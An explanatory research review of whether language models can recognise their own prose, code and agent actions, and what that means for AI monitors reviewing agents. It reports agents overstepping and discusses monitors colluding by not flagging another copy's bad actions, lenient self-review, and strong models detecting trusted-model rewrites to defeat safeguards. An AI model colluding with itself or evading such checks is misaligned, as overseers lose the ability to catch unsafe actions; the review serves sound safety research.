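# Can language models recognise their own code and agent actions as they recognise their own prose?

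## What self-recognition is, and why it matters for models that monitor agents

In research on language models, self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from output produced by another source. Much of the research concerns prose, such as summaries of news articles. But models now also write software and operate computers, and other models check that work, which raises the question of whether models can recognise code and agent actions as their own.

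Suppose a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision) has fixed a bug. It submits a patch of forty changed lines in three files, with a one-line description. A reviewer must approve the patch before it joins the shared codebase. The reviewer is a second copy of the same model, running in a fresh conversation with instructions to look for errors and security holes. It isn't told who wrote the patch. If it can tell anyway, its verdict may depend on the author as well as the code.

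This is close to ordinary practice. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents already review their own pull requests (proposals to merge a patch into a codebase). OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its coding models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max, and reports that every pull request inside the company gets an automatic review.

### What a monitor reads

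A monitor is a model that reads another system's outputs or actions and flags those that look wrong or unsafe. The reviewer of the patch is one. Other monitors judge single steps while the agent is still working. An agent acts through a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and passes its actions to the environment. The model emits a tool call, such as a shell command that deletes a branch. The harness runs it and returns the result, and the model then emits the next call. A trajectory is the ordered record of these actions and what the environment returned after each.

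Little of this is prose, and some monitors see hardly any of the agent's prose. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier built on a language model decides whether to allow potentially harmful tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool outputs. Anthropic wanted the classifier to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said", because an agent can write a persuasive excuse for a bad command. When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool outputs back, the classifier did worse on a test set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

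OpenAI's monitor sees more of the transcript. *Auto-review*, the documentation for a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a reviewer that is itself a Codex agent. The reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, the relevant tool calls and outputs, and the action awaiting approval, but none of the agent's hidden reasoning. It therefore sees some of the agent's prose, which could reveal the author even if the command alone would not.

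Developers rely heavily on such monitors. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues' *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits that need no approval, and the reviewer decided on the other 720 in place of a person, refusing seven. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use the classifier unless the user had chosen otherwise. In Anthropic's supporting experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no codebase of their own at risk, but the result explains why people let a classifier review commands for them. Monitoring also extends beyond single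 commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole trajectories after a long-running model failed in ways that its earlier evaluations had not captured.

An agent and its monitor can be different models. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company first described it, so it would have judged agents running on the same model as well as agents running on related Claude models.

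Findings about prose may not carry over to code and agent actions. A writer makes hundreds of free choices on a page of prose, but every model types the command `git status` the same way. Patches and long sequences of steps allow more choices than a single command, such as which variable name or flag to use and whether to run the tests before or after the edit. The results in a trajectory come from the environment, so the agent did not write them the way it writes a summary.

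### Three things that are easy to confuse

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) separates self-recognition from self-preference, which is a model's tendency, when judging, to rate its own output above equally good output from others. A model's "own" text here is text that the same underlying model generated, perhaps in another session under other instructions. The word implies nothing about whether the model has any notion of itself. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that "self" could also mean a single running instance, a whole model family, or AI-generated text in general.

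Khullar and colleagues describe self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to judge the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Experiments have measured this bias in coding and tool use.

Self-recognition and self-preference can each occur without the other. Suppose a model writes long functions with a comment on every step and, as a judge, gives high marks to code in that style. It will rank its own code above terser code that works equally well, but it will also favour anyone else's code in that style, so it shows self-preference without self-recognition. Khullar and colleagues cite work that traces self-preference to a similar cause: judges give higher scores to text that they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. A model would have self-recognition without self-preference if it could always pick out its own patches by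 a quirk in how it names variables, but graded all patches by whether the tests pass.

Self-attribution bias requires neither self-recognition nor self-preference. Suppose a different model wrote a patch, and the conversation presents it as the judge's own earlier output. If the judge rates the patch as safer than when a user pasted in the same lines, the framing has changed its judgement, even though it had no work of its own to recognise and no rival patch to compare. Conversely, the judge that favours comments might give a patch the same mark in either framing, and so show self-preference without self-attribution bias.

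Self-preference is harder to prove than self-attribution bias. As Khullar and colleagues point out, a model may favour its own answers because it is the stronger model and its answers are better. An experiment on self-preference therefore has to show that the outputs were equally good, which is difficult. An experiment on self-attribution bias compares an action with itself, so a difference in quality cannot explain the result.

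### Why a monitor might go easy on its own work

A monitor could be lenient through bias or by intent. A biased monitor gives a milder verdict, without planning to, on an action that looks familiar or that the conversation attributes to it. Khullar and colleagues liken this to the way people judge a course of action more kindly after committing to it. To be lenient on purpose, the monitor would need aims that its developers did not give it, and would have to infer that another copy of itself took the action and then choose not to report it. Researchers call this collusion, and St. Amand and colleagues give both biased judgement and collusion as reasons to measure self-recognition.

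Bias and deliberate collusion look alike from outside, since in both cases the monitor gives a bad action a good mark. Khullar and colleagues observed lenient monitoring in models that they consider very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that a monitor can be lenient without intending to collude, and that leniency may be poor evidence of intent. Collusion depends more on self-recognition than bias does, because a monitor can be biased without knowing whose action it is reading, but to collude it has to know or at least suspect.

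A model may also miss flaws in its own work without recognising the work as its own, because two copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge. A reviewer that does not know that a library call is unsafe will pass any patch that uses it, whoever wrote it. This is a reason to be wary of letting a model check its own work, but it does not depend on recognition, so experiments on self-recognition have to control for it.

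### Signal, reading, judgement

The evidence on code and agent actions addresses three questions: whether the output carries a signal of which model produced it, whether the model can detect that signal, and whether that signal changes the model's judgement.

An authorship signal consists of regularities in an output from which a trained classifier can identify the model that produced it. The classifier can be very simple. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) used one that counts short runs of characters and learns from labelled programs which runs go with which model. Its success shows that the programs contain a signal, but not that the model that wrote them can use it. The classifier learns from many labelled examples, whereas researchers usually question the model zero-shot, with no training for the task and no examples, so the model must already have learned what its own output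 typically looks like.

Barkhordar and Thapa found this gap in normalised code, which they made by rewriting code to remove comments, type hints, local names and formatting while keeping its behaviour. On most pairings of models, their classifier still identified which model wrote the code well above chance, but the language models mostly did no better than guessing when asked directly.

A model that can recognise its own output may still not use that ability when it monitors an agent. In a self-recognition test the model has to identify the author, but as a monitor it has to judge whether code or actions are dangerous. It might name the author correctly whenever someone asks and still ignore authorship when it reviews a patch, just as a teacher can know a pupil's handwriting and mark the essay fairly.

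Leniency does not imply recognition either. The layout of a conversation can suggest who wrote the output, and a monitor's verdict can change with that apparent author even when the monitor has detected no sign of authorship in the output itself. This is why the third question contains the word "because". To show that recognition causes leniency, an experimenter has to change how well the model recognises its work, keep everything else as steady as possible, and check whether the verdicts change.

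### How the tests work

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of labelled turns, some from the user and some from the assistant, which is the model itself. In user-turn presentation, the researcher puts the output being judged in a user's message. In assistant-turn presentation, the researcher puts it in an earlier assistant turn, as if the model had said it. Researchers can write assistant turns themselves, so the text in them may come from anyone. The reviewer in the opening case starts a fresh conversation, so it would receive the patch in a user turn. If the developer had instead asked the agent that wrote the patch whether it was safe to merge, the patch would have been in an assistant turn.

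Presentation and true authorship can vary independently. Khullar and colleagues call a judgement on-policy when the model judges an action that it generated itself, and off-policy when it judges a fixed action from another source. Write *r*(*x*, *p*) for the rating that a model gives to output *x* under presentation *p*, with higher ratings more favourable. In the simplest case,

- self-attribution bias is *r*(*x*, assistant turn) − *r*(*x*, user turn), for one and the same *x*;
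- self-preference is *r*(own, *p*) − *r*(other, *p*), for one and the same *p* and two equally good outputs.

In a self-recognition test, a model must judge who wrote an output rather than rate it. Panickssery and colleagues used two formats that later studies have kept. In a pairwise test, the model sees two outputs and must say which one it wrote. In an individual test, it sees one output and must say whether it wrote it.

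The pairwise format gives the model more information, since it can compare the two texts directly, but models tend to favour an option because of its position. When Panickssery and colleagues asked for preferences and then swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A harder problem is the quality heuristic, where a model claims whichever text it judges better. Such a model will seem to recognise itself when the other text comes from a weak model, but against a strong model it will claim the other text and score below the 50% expected from guessing.

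An individual test is closer to the position of a monitor that has one command in front of it. Here the danger is a standing inclination to say yes or no. GPT-4, in the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, was extremely reluctant to claim any text, including its own; GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned the other way. Raw accuracy mixes that inclination up with ability. Balanced accuracy, which Barkhordar and Thapa report for this reason, is the average of the success rate on a model's own items and the success rate on others' items:

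balanced accuracy = ½ [ P("yes" | own) + P("no" | other) ]

Chance is 50%, however the items divide between own and other.

Raw accuracy can rank a model that always answers "no" above one that can partly tell its own code from others'. Suppose a test has 100 items by the model and 200 by others, the same proportion that Barkhordar and Thapa used. A model that always answers "no" gets all 200 of the others' items right and all 100 of its own wrong. Its raw accuracy is 66.7%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 0% on its own items and 100% on the others'. A model that answers "yes" to 70 of its own items and 90 of the others' is right 70 + 110 = 180 times. Its raw accuracy is only 60%, but its balanced accuracy is 62.5%, the average of 70% and 55%.

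Balanced accuracy corrects only for a model's tendency to favour "yes" or "no". A model that says it wrote every tidy program it sees will still score above 50% if it writes tidier programs than the other models do, even though it doesn't recognise its own code.

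## Asking models to pick out their own prose, and what changes when the text is code

Researchers first tested self-recognition on prose. In 2024 and 2025, some found that models could pick out their own writing, while others found that models did little better than guessing. Their tests differed in how many texts a model saw, whose writing appeared alongside its own and how the researchers scored the answers. In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues ran the same set of tests on prose and coding answers, so the two can be compared directly.

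### Summaries and continuations

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. They had Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter version), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise the same articles, in one sentence of at most 30 words for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail. They matched the punctuation and opening capitals of the models' summaries to those of the human ones, so that formatting would not reveal the author.

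In the pairwise test, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the two other models and of humans with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored close to 50%. All three distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of either GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had difficulty telling its own from GPT-4's. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, although the researchers had expected recognition to be easier when the other author was less similar to the model being tested.

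Scores fell for every model in the individual test, and only GPT-4 still showed a clear ability. It rarely claimed any summary, so counting its answers would have hidden that ability. The researchers instead compared the probability *c* that the model gave to "yes" for its own summary and for another author's summary of the same article:

score = *c*(own) / [*c*(own) + *c*(other)]

Suppose a model is asked whether it wrote each of two summaries, and it gives "yes" a 2% chance for its own and 1% for the other. It would answer "no" both times but still score 0.67, where 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.71 against humans, 0.64 against Llama 2 and only 0.53 against GPT-3.5.

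The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a narrow task) to pick out their own summaries in pairs drawn from 500 articles. GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its self-preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90. When it was trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and its self-preference score from 0.43 to 0.97. Training on one dataset also raised GPT-3.5's recognition score on the other, to about 0.75. Panickssery and colleagues report that both models passed 90% accuracy after training, but the scores they tabulate for Llama 2 stay below 0.8. Across the fine-tuned versions, models that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly.

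The researchers suggest that recognition causes the preference, and they tested some rival explanations. One was that training had improved the summaries, but judges slightly preferred those the models wrote before training. Another was that any fine-tuning would change both the recognition and preference scores, so the researchers also trained models on unrelated choices, such as which summary was longer or contained more vowels. These models' scores fell on the same line.

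That second check can also count against their suggestion. After training on CNN/DailyMail to pick the summary with more vowels, GPT-3.5 scored 0.18 on recognition there and 0.17 on self-preference. Counting vowels teaches a model nothing about authorship, yet it moved both scores to almost the same value. The model may have kept choosing by vowels whichever question it was asked. Similarly, a model trained to choose its own summary may keep choosing it when asked which summary is better. The two scores would then rise together without recognition causing preference. Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the causal claim but don't fully establish it.

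A second positive result came from Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, who included a self-recognition task in their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which tests models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery describe a task based on it in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024). A model reads the opening of a human text and writes a continuation, which it later has to tell from the real one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the findings of Laine and colleagues as mixed across models, with some clearly above chance.

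A positive result in Laine and colleagues' test is hard to interpret because a human wrote the other text. A model could pass by spotting which text a machine wrote, without knowing which machine. Current models are very good at that. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, gave 15 models 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine texts, and asked whether a human or a machine had written each one. The 2026 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 93.7% accuracy. Some models detected their own text slightly better than text from others of their generation, and some slightly worse.

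This explanation fits the earliest studies less well, because the two oldest models Yuan and colleagues tested, from 2023 and early 2024, averaged only 52.0%. But it means that a current model's success at telling its own writing from a human's is weak evidence of self-recognition. A monitor that checks several agents would in any case need to tell one model's work from another's.

### Choosing the best answer instead of one's own

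*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) compared models only with other models, using a test based on the security questions banks ask to check a customer's identity. Ten models each wrote 500 questions whose answers were meant to help them tell themselves from other models. All ten then answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. Each model was then shown a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, varied the order of the answers, and repeated the test with answers limited to 100 or 250 words. They collected more than 45,000 choices from each model.

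Given two answers of unrestricted length, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time. GPT-3.5's results suggest that this was not self-recognition. It chose its own answer over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time and scored below 50% against all nine rivals. A model that could not tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5 could tell them apart but usually chose its rival's answer as its own.

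When asked which answer they had written, most models tended to pick answers from the same few strong models, in an order that roughly matched public leaderboards. Davidson and colleagues also asked the models which answer they preferred, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They concluded that the models were using the quality heuristic, which means picking the answer they judged best.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that this comes from training. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model asked to pick out its own answer may pick the one it rates best. Different developers' human raters probably like similar answers, which would explain why different models picked the same model's answers.

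Some models reached over 90% on particular questions, often because their answers had a recognisable opening. Llama 3 70B tended to start by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. In the 100-word version, Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer 82% of the time when the answer had such a preamble and 62% when it had neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. Both stayed above chance without these cues, but their answers were also among those that other models most often picked as their own, so the remaining accuracy could reflect answer quality rather than self-recognition.

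A chat reply can include compliments or apologies around a program, but these don't belong in a shell command or a patch. Tests on prose may therefore overstate how well a model would recognise its own work in the actions that a monitor reads.

### One text at a time

A monitor often has to judge a single action with nothing to compare it with. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on single texts. Each model responded to 20 prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion pieces, writing 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. It first answered whether it had written the text, then picked the author from a list of the ten models.

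On the yes-or-no question, none of the ten models beat the 90% accuracy they would have got by always answering "no". Their average was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, although longer texts should contain more clues. Most models answered "no" to almost everything. When they had to name the author, their accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both lengths, while random guessing would have given 10%. On the long texts, 97.7% of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten ever named themselves on the long texts, and five on the short ones.

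Bai and colleagues checked whether the models knew who they were. Nine of the ten always gave the right model family when asked "Who are you?", but GLM-4.5 said half the time that it was Claude. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini, which suggests another cause. As in the quality heuristic, a model might judge a text to be good, but then attribute it to a famous model instead of itself, even if it had written the text.

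The study gives strong evidence that models cannot identify who wrote a text, but weaker evidence that they cannot recognise their own, because raw accuracy can hide a modest ability to do so. For example, a model that said "yes" to half of its own 100 texts and to a quarter of the 900 others would have a raw accuracy of 72.5%, close to the average that Bai and colleagues found on the long texts. Its balanced accuracy would be 62.5%.

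The test may have measured reluctance to claim authorship in the models that almost always said "no". It cannot distinguish a model that recognises its work but will not say so from one that does not recognise it. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning included the statement that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers had trained commercial models to avoid such claims.

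In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested self-recognition without asking a model to claim authorship. One model wrote a story, a second model (sometimes the same one) changed part of it, and the first model had to find the changed part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, the models consistently beat random guessing, though by amounts that varied widely between writer-editor pairs. They did worse on longer stories and had the most trouble locating changes near the beginning and end.

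This is closer to real coding, where several authors may edit one file. But a model can find the changed part by noticing a shift in style, without recognising either writer. To show self-recognition, the author model would have to find the change more reliably than other models reading the same story.

### Code and prose in the same tests

St. Amand and colleagues collected answers to 250 prompts from four public datasets:

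- 50 asked for summaries of how-to articles (from WikiSum).
- 100 came from conversations that people had held with chatbots (ShareGPT).
- 50 were sensitive questions, such as how to fake a bank statement (PKU-SafeRLHF).
- 50 were programming problems (BigCodeBench). One asked for a function that splits a spreadsheet file into smaller files and shuffles the rows in each.

Every model answered every prompt and then served as a judge. The researchers used 21 models from seven companies for the main user-turn tests, and 13 of them for comparisons that included the assistant turn. They ran three models both with and without written reasoning, which made 24 judges in the user-turn tests.

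Every judge took pairwise and individual tests in the user turn, and the smaller group of 13 models also took both tests in the assistant turn. In the user turn, the researchers told the judge it had written one of two responses in another conversation. In the assistant turn, they told it they had replaced one of its two previous responses. In the individual tests, they said half of the responses were its own, which gave it less reason to answer "no" by default. They also swapped the order of the pairs and the meaning of the answer digits, and scored the individual tests by balanced accuracy.

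Judges did better when comparing a pair of responses than when judging a single one, and better when the text was in the user turn than in the assistant turn. When given pairs, the strongest judges recognised coding answers as well as prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (without written reasoning) reached about 80% or more on all four sets. Qwen 3.0 80B was also well above chance on all four and did best on the summaries, at about 95%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several sets.

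Single responses were much harder to judge, and most judges scored closer to 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 still did well on three of the four sets, but its score dropped sharply on code. It also did worse on code when it reasoned in writing before answering. GPT-4.1 was the exception and did well on all four sets. A model's success with pairs of programs therefore poorly predicts how well it would do as a monitor reading one program.

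Stronger judges were generally more accurate. St. Amand and colleagues measured strength using Elo scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On the usual Elo scale, people prefer the answers of a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. The table gives the correlation between a judge's Elo score and its accuracy, first for all pairings of judge and rival, then for pairings in which the two models were within 20 Elo points of each other.

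| Prompts | Pairwise, all pairings | Pairwise, similar Elo | Individual, all pairings | Individual, similar Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.47 |
| Conversation | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Code | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

In the paired format, code behaves much like the other sets. Most of the correlation disappears when judge and rival have similar ratings, as one would expect if strong judges succeed mostly because their answers are better. In both formats, code keeps the largest correlation among similarly rated models. This might mean that stronger models are better at recognising their code, or that Elo is a poor measure of programming skill. People on Arena vote on all sorts of answers, so two models with the same rating may write code of different quality. Few pairings remain after the restriction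 to similar ratings, and many match models from the same developer. St. Amand and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary.

Both sides of the comparison also mix prose and code. Some of the ShareGPT conversations ask for code, and answers to programming problems can include explanations. St. Amand and colleagues do not report removing these explanations, so a judge that picked its own coding answer may have recognised only the way it introduces a solution.

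### Separating recognition from a taste for quality

To find out how much the quality heuristic contributed, St. Amand and colleagues related each judge's accuracy to its lead over the model that wrote the other response. They fitted

*y* = *βx* + *α*

where *y* is accuracy, *x* is the judge's Elo score minus the other model's, and *α* is the accuracy that the fit predicts when the two scores are equal. The slope *β* is the same for all judges within a format, but *α* differs from judge to judge and from one set of prompts to another. If judges relied only on quality, and Elo measured quality perfectly, *α* would be 50%.

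In user-turn pairs, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which a model outrated the other. GPT-4.1's predicted accuracy against an equally rated model was 53%, averaged over the four sets of prompts. By the same fit, it would recognise its own response 68% of the time against a model rated 100 points lower and 38% of the time against one rated 100 points higher. Whether it appeared to recognise itself would therefore depend on which model it was tested against.

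| Format | Slope per 100 Elo points | Average accuracy at equal Elo | Judges above 50% at equal Elo | Judges whose 95% interval lies wholly above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turn, pairwise | 15 points | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| User turn, individual | 6 points | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Assistant turn, pairwise | 9 points | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Assistant turn, individual | 5 points | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

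The slopes for the individual tests look small partly because half of a balanced score comes from the judge's own responses, and that half stays the same regardless of the rival. The difference in Elo explained 23% to 34% of the variation in a judge's accuracy within a set of prompts, and it mattered about as much in individual tests as in paired tests.

The researchers also ran 18 of the judges on nearly identical prompts that asked which response was better instead of which was their own. When the judges saw responses in pairs, scores on one question explained 61% to 89% of the variation in scores on the other (*R*²), depending on the set of prompts. With single responses, the figure ranged from 4% to 75%, partly because most scores in that format are close to 50%, which leaves little variation to explain.

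Quality doesn't seem to explain everything, since most judges still scored above 50% at equal Elo. These scores varied greatly between models. With pairs in the user turn, Qwen 3.0 80B scored highest at 78%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75%. With single responses, both fell to 51%, while Claude Opus 4.1 still scored 62% and GPT-4.1 scored 60%. When the single response appeared in the assistant turn, no judge scored above 54.4%.

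St. Amand and colleagues read the remainder as self-recognition, but three other explanations are possible. One is that a model may claim its own response over an equally good one just because it prefers the style it writes in. Arena Elo is based on people's votes rather than each judge's preferences, so equal Elo does not rule this out.

Length is another possible cue. A judge that tends to write longer responses could often identify its own by picking the longer one. The researchers did not control for length, and they mention Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that a Llama 3 model did worse when the texts were similar in length.

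The third, correctness, matters most for code. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for whether the programs worked. If one program runs and the other has an obvious bug, a model that picks the working one as its own may be spotting the bug rather than recognising its own style. A model that programs well would then score well above 50% even if it could not recognise its own style at all.

The result is also hard to apply to code because the accuracies at equal Elo combine all four sets of prompts. "21 of 23 judges" therefore does not mean that 21 judges recognised their own code, since the recognition that remains at equal Elo could come mostly from the other three sets. Barkhordar and Thapa's tests on normalised code address part of this problem, because normalisation removes much of the surface style.

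The quality heuristic could matter for safety even where a model cannot recognise its own output. Some proposed safeguards let a trusted but weaker model rewrite parts of a stronger model's output that look dangerous. The stronger model might detect the replacement just because it is worse than what the stronger model would have written. St. Amand and colleagues warn that differences in quality alone may defeat such safeguards.

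### How far test format explains the disagreement

St. Amand and colleagues argue that much of the conflict between earlier studies comes from differences in test design. Their evidence is good for one of these differences, the number of texts a model saw at once. Panickssery and colleagues found that models scored lower when shown single texts than when shown pairs, and St. Amand and colleagues found the same across many more models. This helps explain why Bai and colleagues, who used only single texts, were much more pessimistic.

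GPT-4.1 took part in both studies, and its results show how much performance can depend on the question. Bai and colleagues report that it always named itself when it had to choose an author from a list. A model that does this will be right exactly one time in ten, even if it can partly tell which texts are its own. St. Amand and colleagues asked it about one response at a time, told it that half were its own, and corrected for any tendency to say "yes". On that test it was among the best-performing models.

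A likely reason Panickssery and colleagues disagreed with Davidson and colleagues is that they chose different rivals. Panickssery and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two weaker models and with humans, while Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, against nine models. GPT-4 Turbo chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 66% of the time, but over the other eight models' answers only 31% to 49% of the time. If Davidson and colleagues had tested it against GPT-3.5 alone, they too could have reported a model that recognised itself. The number of texts can't explain their disagreement, since both used pairs. Conversation format can't explain the earlier conflict either, since all the studies involved put the texts in the user turn.

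The two studies' results are therefore compatible, but the researchers disagree about what counts as self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues counted any success at picking one's own text. Davidson and colleagues required a model to succeed against both strong and weak rivals, and none of the models they tested did. By that stricter standard, St. Amand and colleagues' results at equal Elo are the best evidence that some models can recognise their own text, though the ability is usually weak when they see only one response.

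St. Amand and colleagues included neither human text nor a list of possible authors, so they did not reproduce the conditions that Laine and colleagues used or those of Bai and colleagues' second test. But design does not explain all the differences in results, because models differed widely even under identical conditions. The difference in Elo left most of the variation unexplained.

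## Trained classifiers that identify which model wrote a program

A model can recognise its own code only if that code carries signs of which model wrote it. Researchers look for these signs by training a classifier on programs from several models and testing whether it can identify which model wrote other programs. These classifiers usually reach about 90% accuracy or higher when choosing between a few known models. They do far worse on a large benchmark that mixes dozens of models and many kinds of software.

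### What a task fixes and what it leaves free

An author should in principle be harder to identify from code than from prose. The programming language fixes the keywords and punctuation, and the task fixes the inputs and required outputs. Programmers can't bend the rules as prose writers can and still make sense, since a program with a missing bracket doesn't run. Short tasks also have few sensible solutions, so correct programs tend to look alike.

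*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) includes an extreme case in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, each wrote a C program that displays one sentence. The programs differed only in two comments that GPT-4o added. Without those comments the programs are identical, so neither a classifier nor the models that wrote them could tell them apart.

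A slightly larger task leaves more room. Suppose the task is to return the *n* most common words in a text file, ignoring capitals. Here is one correct solution in Python:

```python
from collections import Counter

def top_words(path, n):
    """Return the n most common words in a text file."""
    try:
        with open(path) as file:
            words = file.read().lower().split()
    except FileNotFoundError:
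        return []
    return [word for word, count in Counter(words).most_common(n)]
```

And here is another:

```python
def top_words(path, n):
    d = {}
    for w in open(path).read().lower().split():
        d[w] = d.get(w, 0) + 1
    return sorted(d, key=d.get, reverse=True)[:n]
```

Both programs return the same list if the file exists. Most of what they share, such as opening the file, converting the text to lowercase and counting the words, comes from the task. Their authors chose the other details. The first author wrote a description, used whole words as names, imported a counting tool from Python's standard library and handled the case of a missing file. The second used single letters as names, counted by hand and let a missing file cause an error.

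Some of these choices remain after a program is cleaned. Deleting comments removes the description, and renaming variables hides the difference between `words` and `w`. But the first program still imports a counting tool and handles a missing file, and the second does neither.

*Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that different models' solutions to programming puzzles become more alike when the puzzles are easy. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each solution. They measured its success by F1, which combines the share of a model's programs that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model (100 is perfect). In five of six groups of puzzles, F1 was lowest on the easy ones. For maths and logic, it was 85 on easy puzzles and about 90 on medium and hard ones. The researchers suggest that easy puzzles have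 standard solutions that look nearly the same whichever model writes them.

### Telling machine code from human code

Much of the research on machine-written code covers only how to distinguish it from human-written code. As with prose, a detector can do this without being able to identify which model wrote the code.

Some detectors need no training examples because they rely on token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a language model gives every possible next token a probability. *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024) describes how DetectGPT, a detector for prose, uses these. It makes many slightly altered copies *x′* of a text *x* and computes

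*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x′*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Altering a model's own text usually makes it less probable, so *d* is clearly positive. Altering a human's text may make it more or less probable, so *d* tends to be nearer zero. According to *From Tokens to Files* (2026), all detectors of this kind assume that a reference model finds machine text more predictable than human text.

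The assumption is weaker for code because many of its tokens are predictable whoever writes them. Suppose that the tokens an author chooses freely have an average log-probability of −1 when the author is a machine and −2 when the author is a person. Over 100 freely chosen tokens of prose, the two totals differ by 100. In a 100-token program where syntax and the task determine 90 of the tokens, those 90 have log-probabilities close to zero for both authors, so the totals differ by only about 10.

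Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Codes*, found that detectors built for prose were ineffective on code, and adapted DetectGPT. They used a model trained on code to make the altered copies that DetectGPT compares with the original, so the copies would still be plausible programs. Outsiders cannot see the probabilities inside closed models such as GPT-4, so Yang and colleagues used small open models as stand-ins. One with 160 million parameters worked better than one with billions.

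The adapted method did less well in a later test. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) found that it beat the original DetectGPT, especially on Java, but that its accuracy was still low. Three detectors trained on prose mostly scored around 0.5, and two of them labelled almost all of ChatGPT's code as human. Detectors trained on labelled code did much better. Part of that success may be superficial, because some of ChatGPT's code contained telltale comments such as "replace with your implementation".

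Newer methods try to recover the task a program was written for. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (Ashkenazi et al., 2025) describes a method that estimates the task from the code, then computes each token's probability given that task. The task matters because a model normally writes code in answer to a prompt, and its choices may be predictable only if the prompt is known. The method gave strong results in Python, C++ and Java.

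Classifiers trained on enough labelled examples are very accurate on code similar to their training data. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a public competition, describes a version of Qwen3-32B trained to separate human from machine code. It made 601 errors on 100,000 validation programs, which were in Python, C++ and Java. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026), which describes another entry, explains that the training data covered the same three languages. The competition's final test adds other languages.

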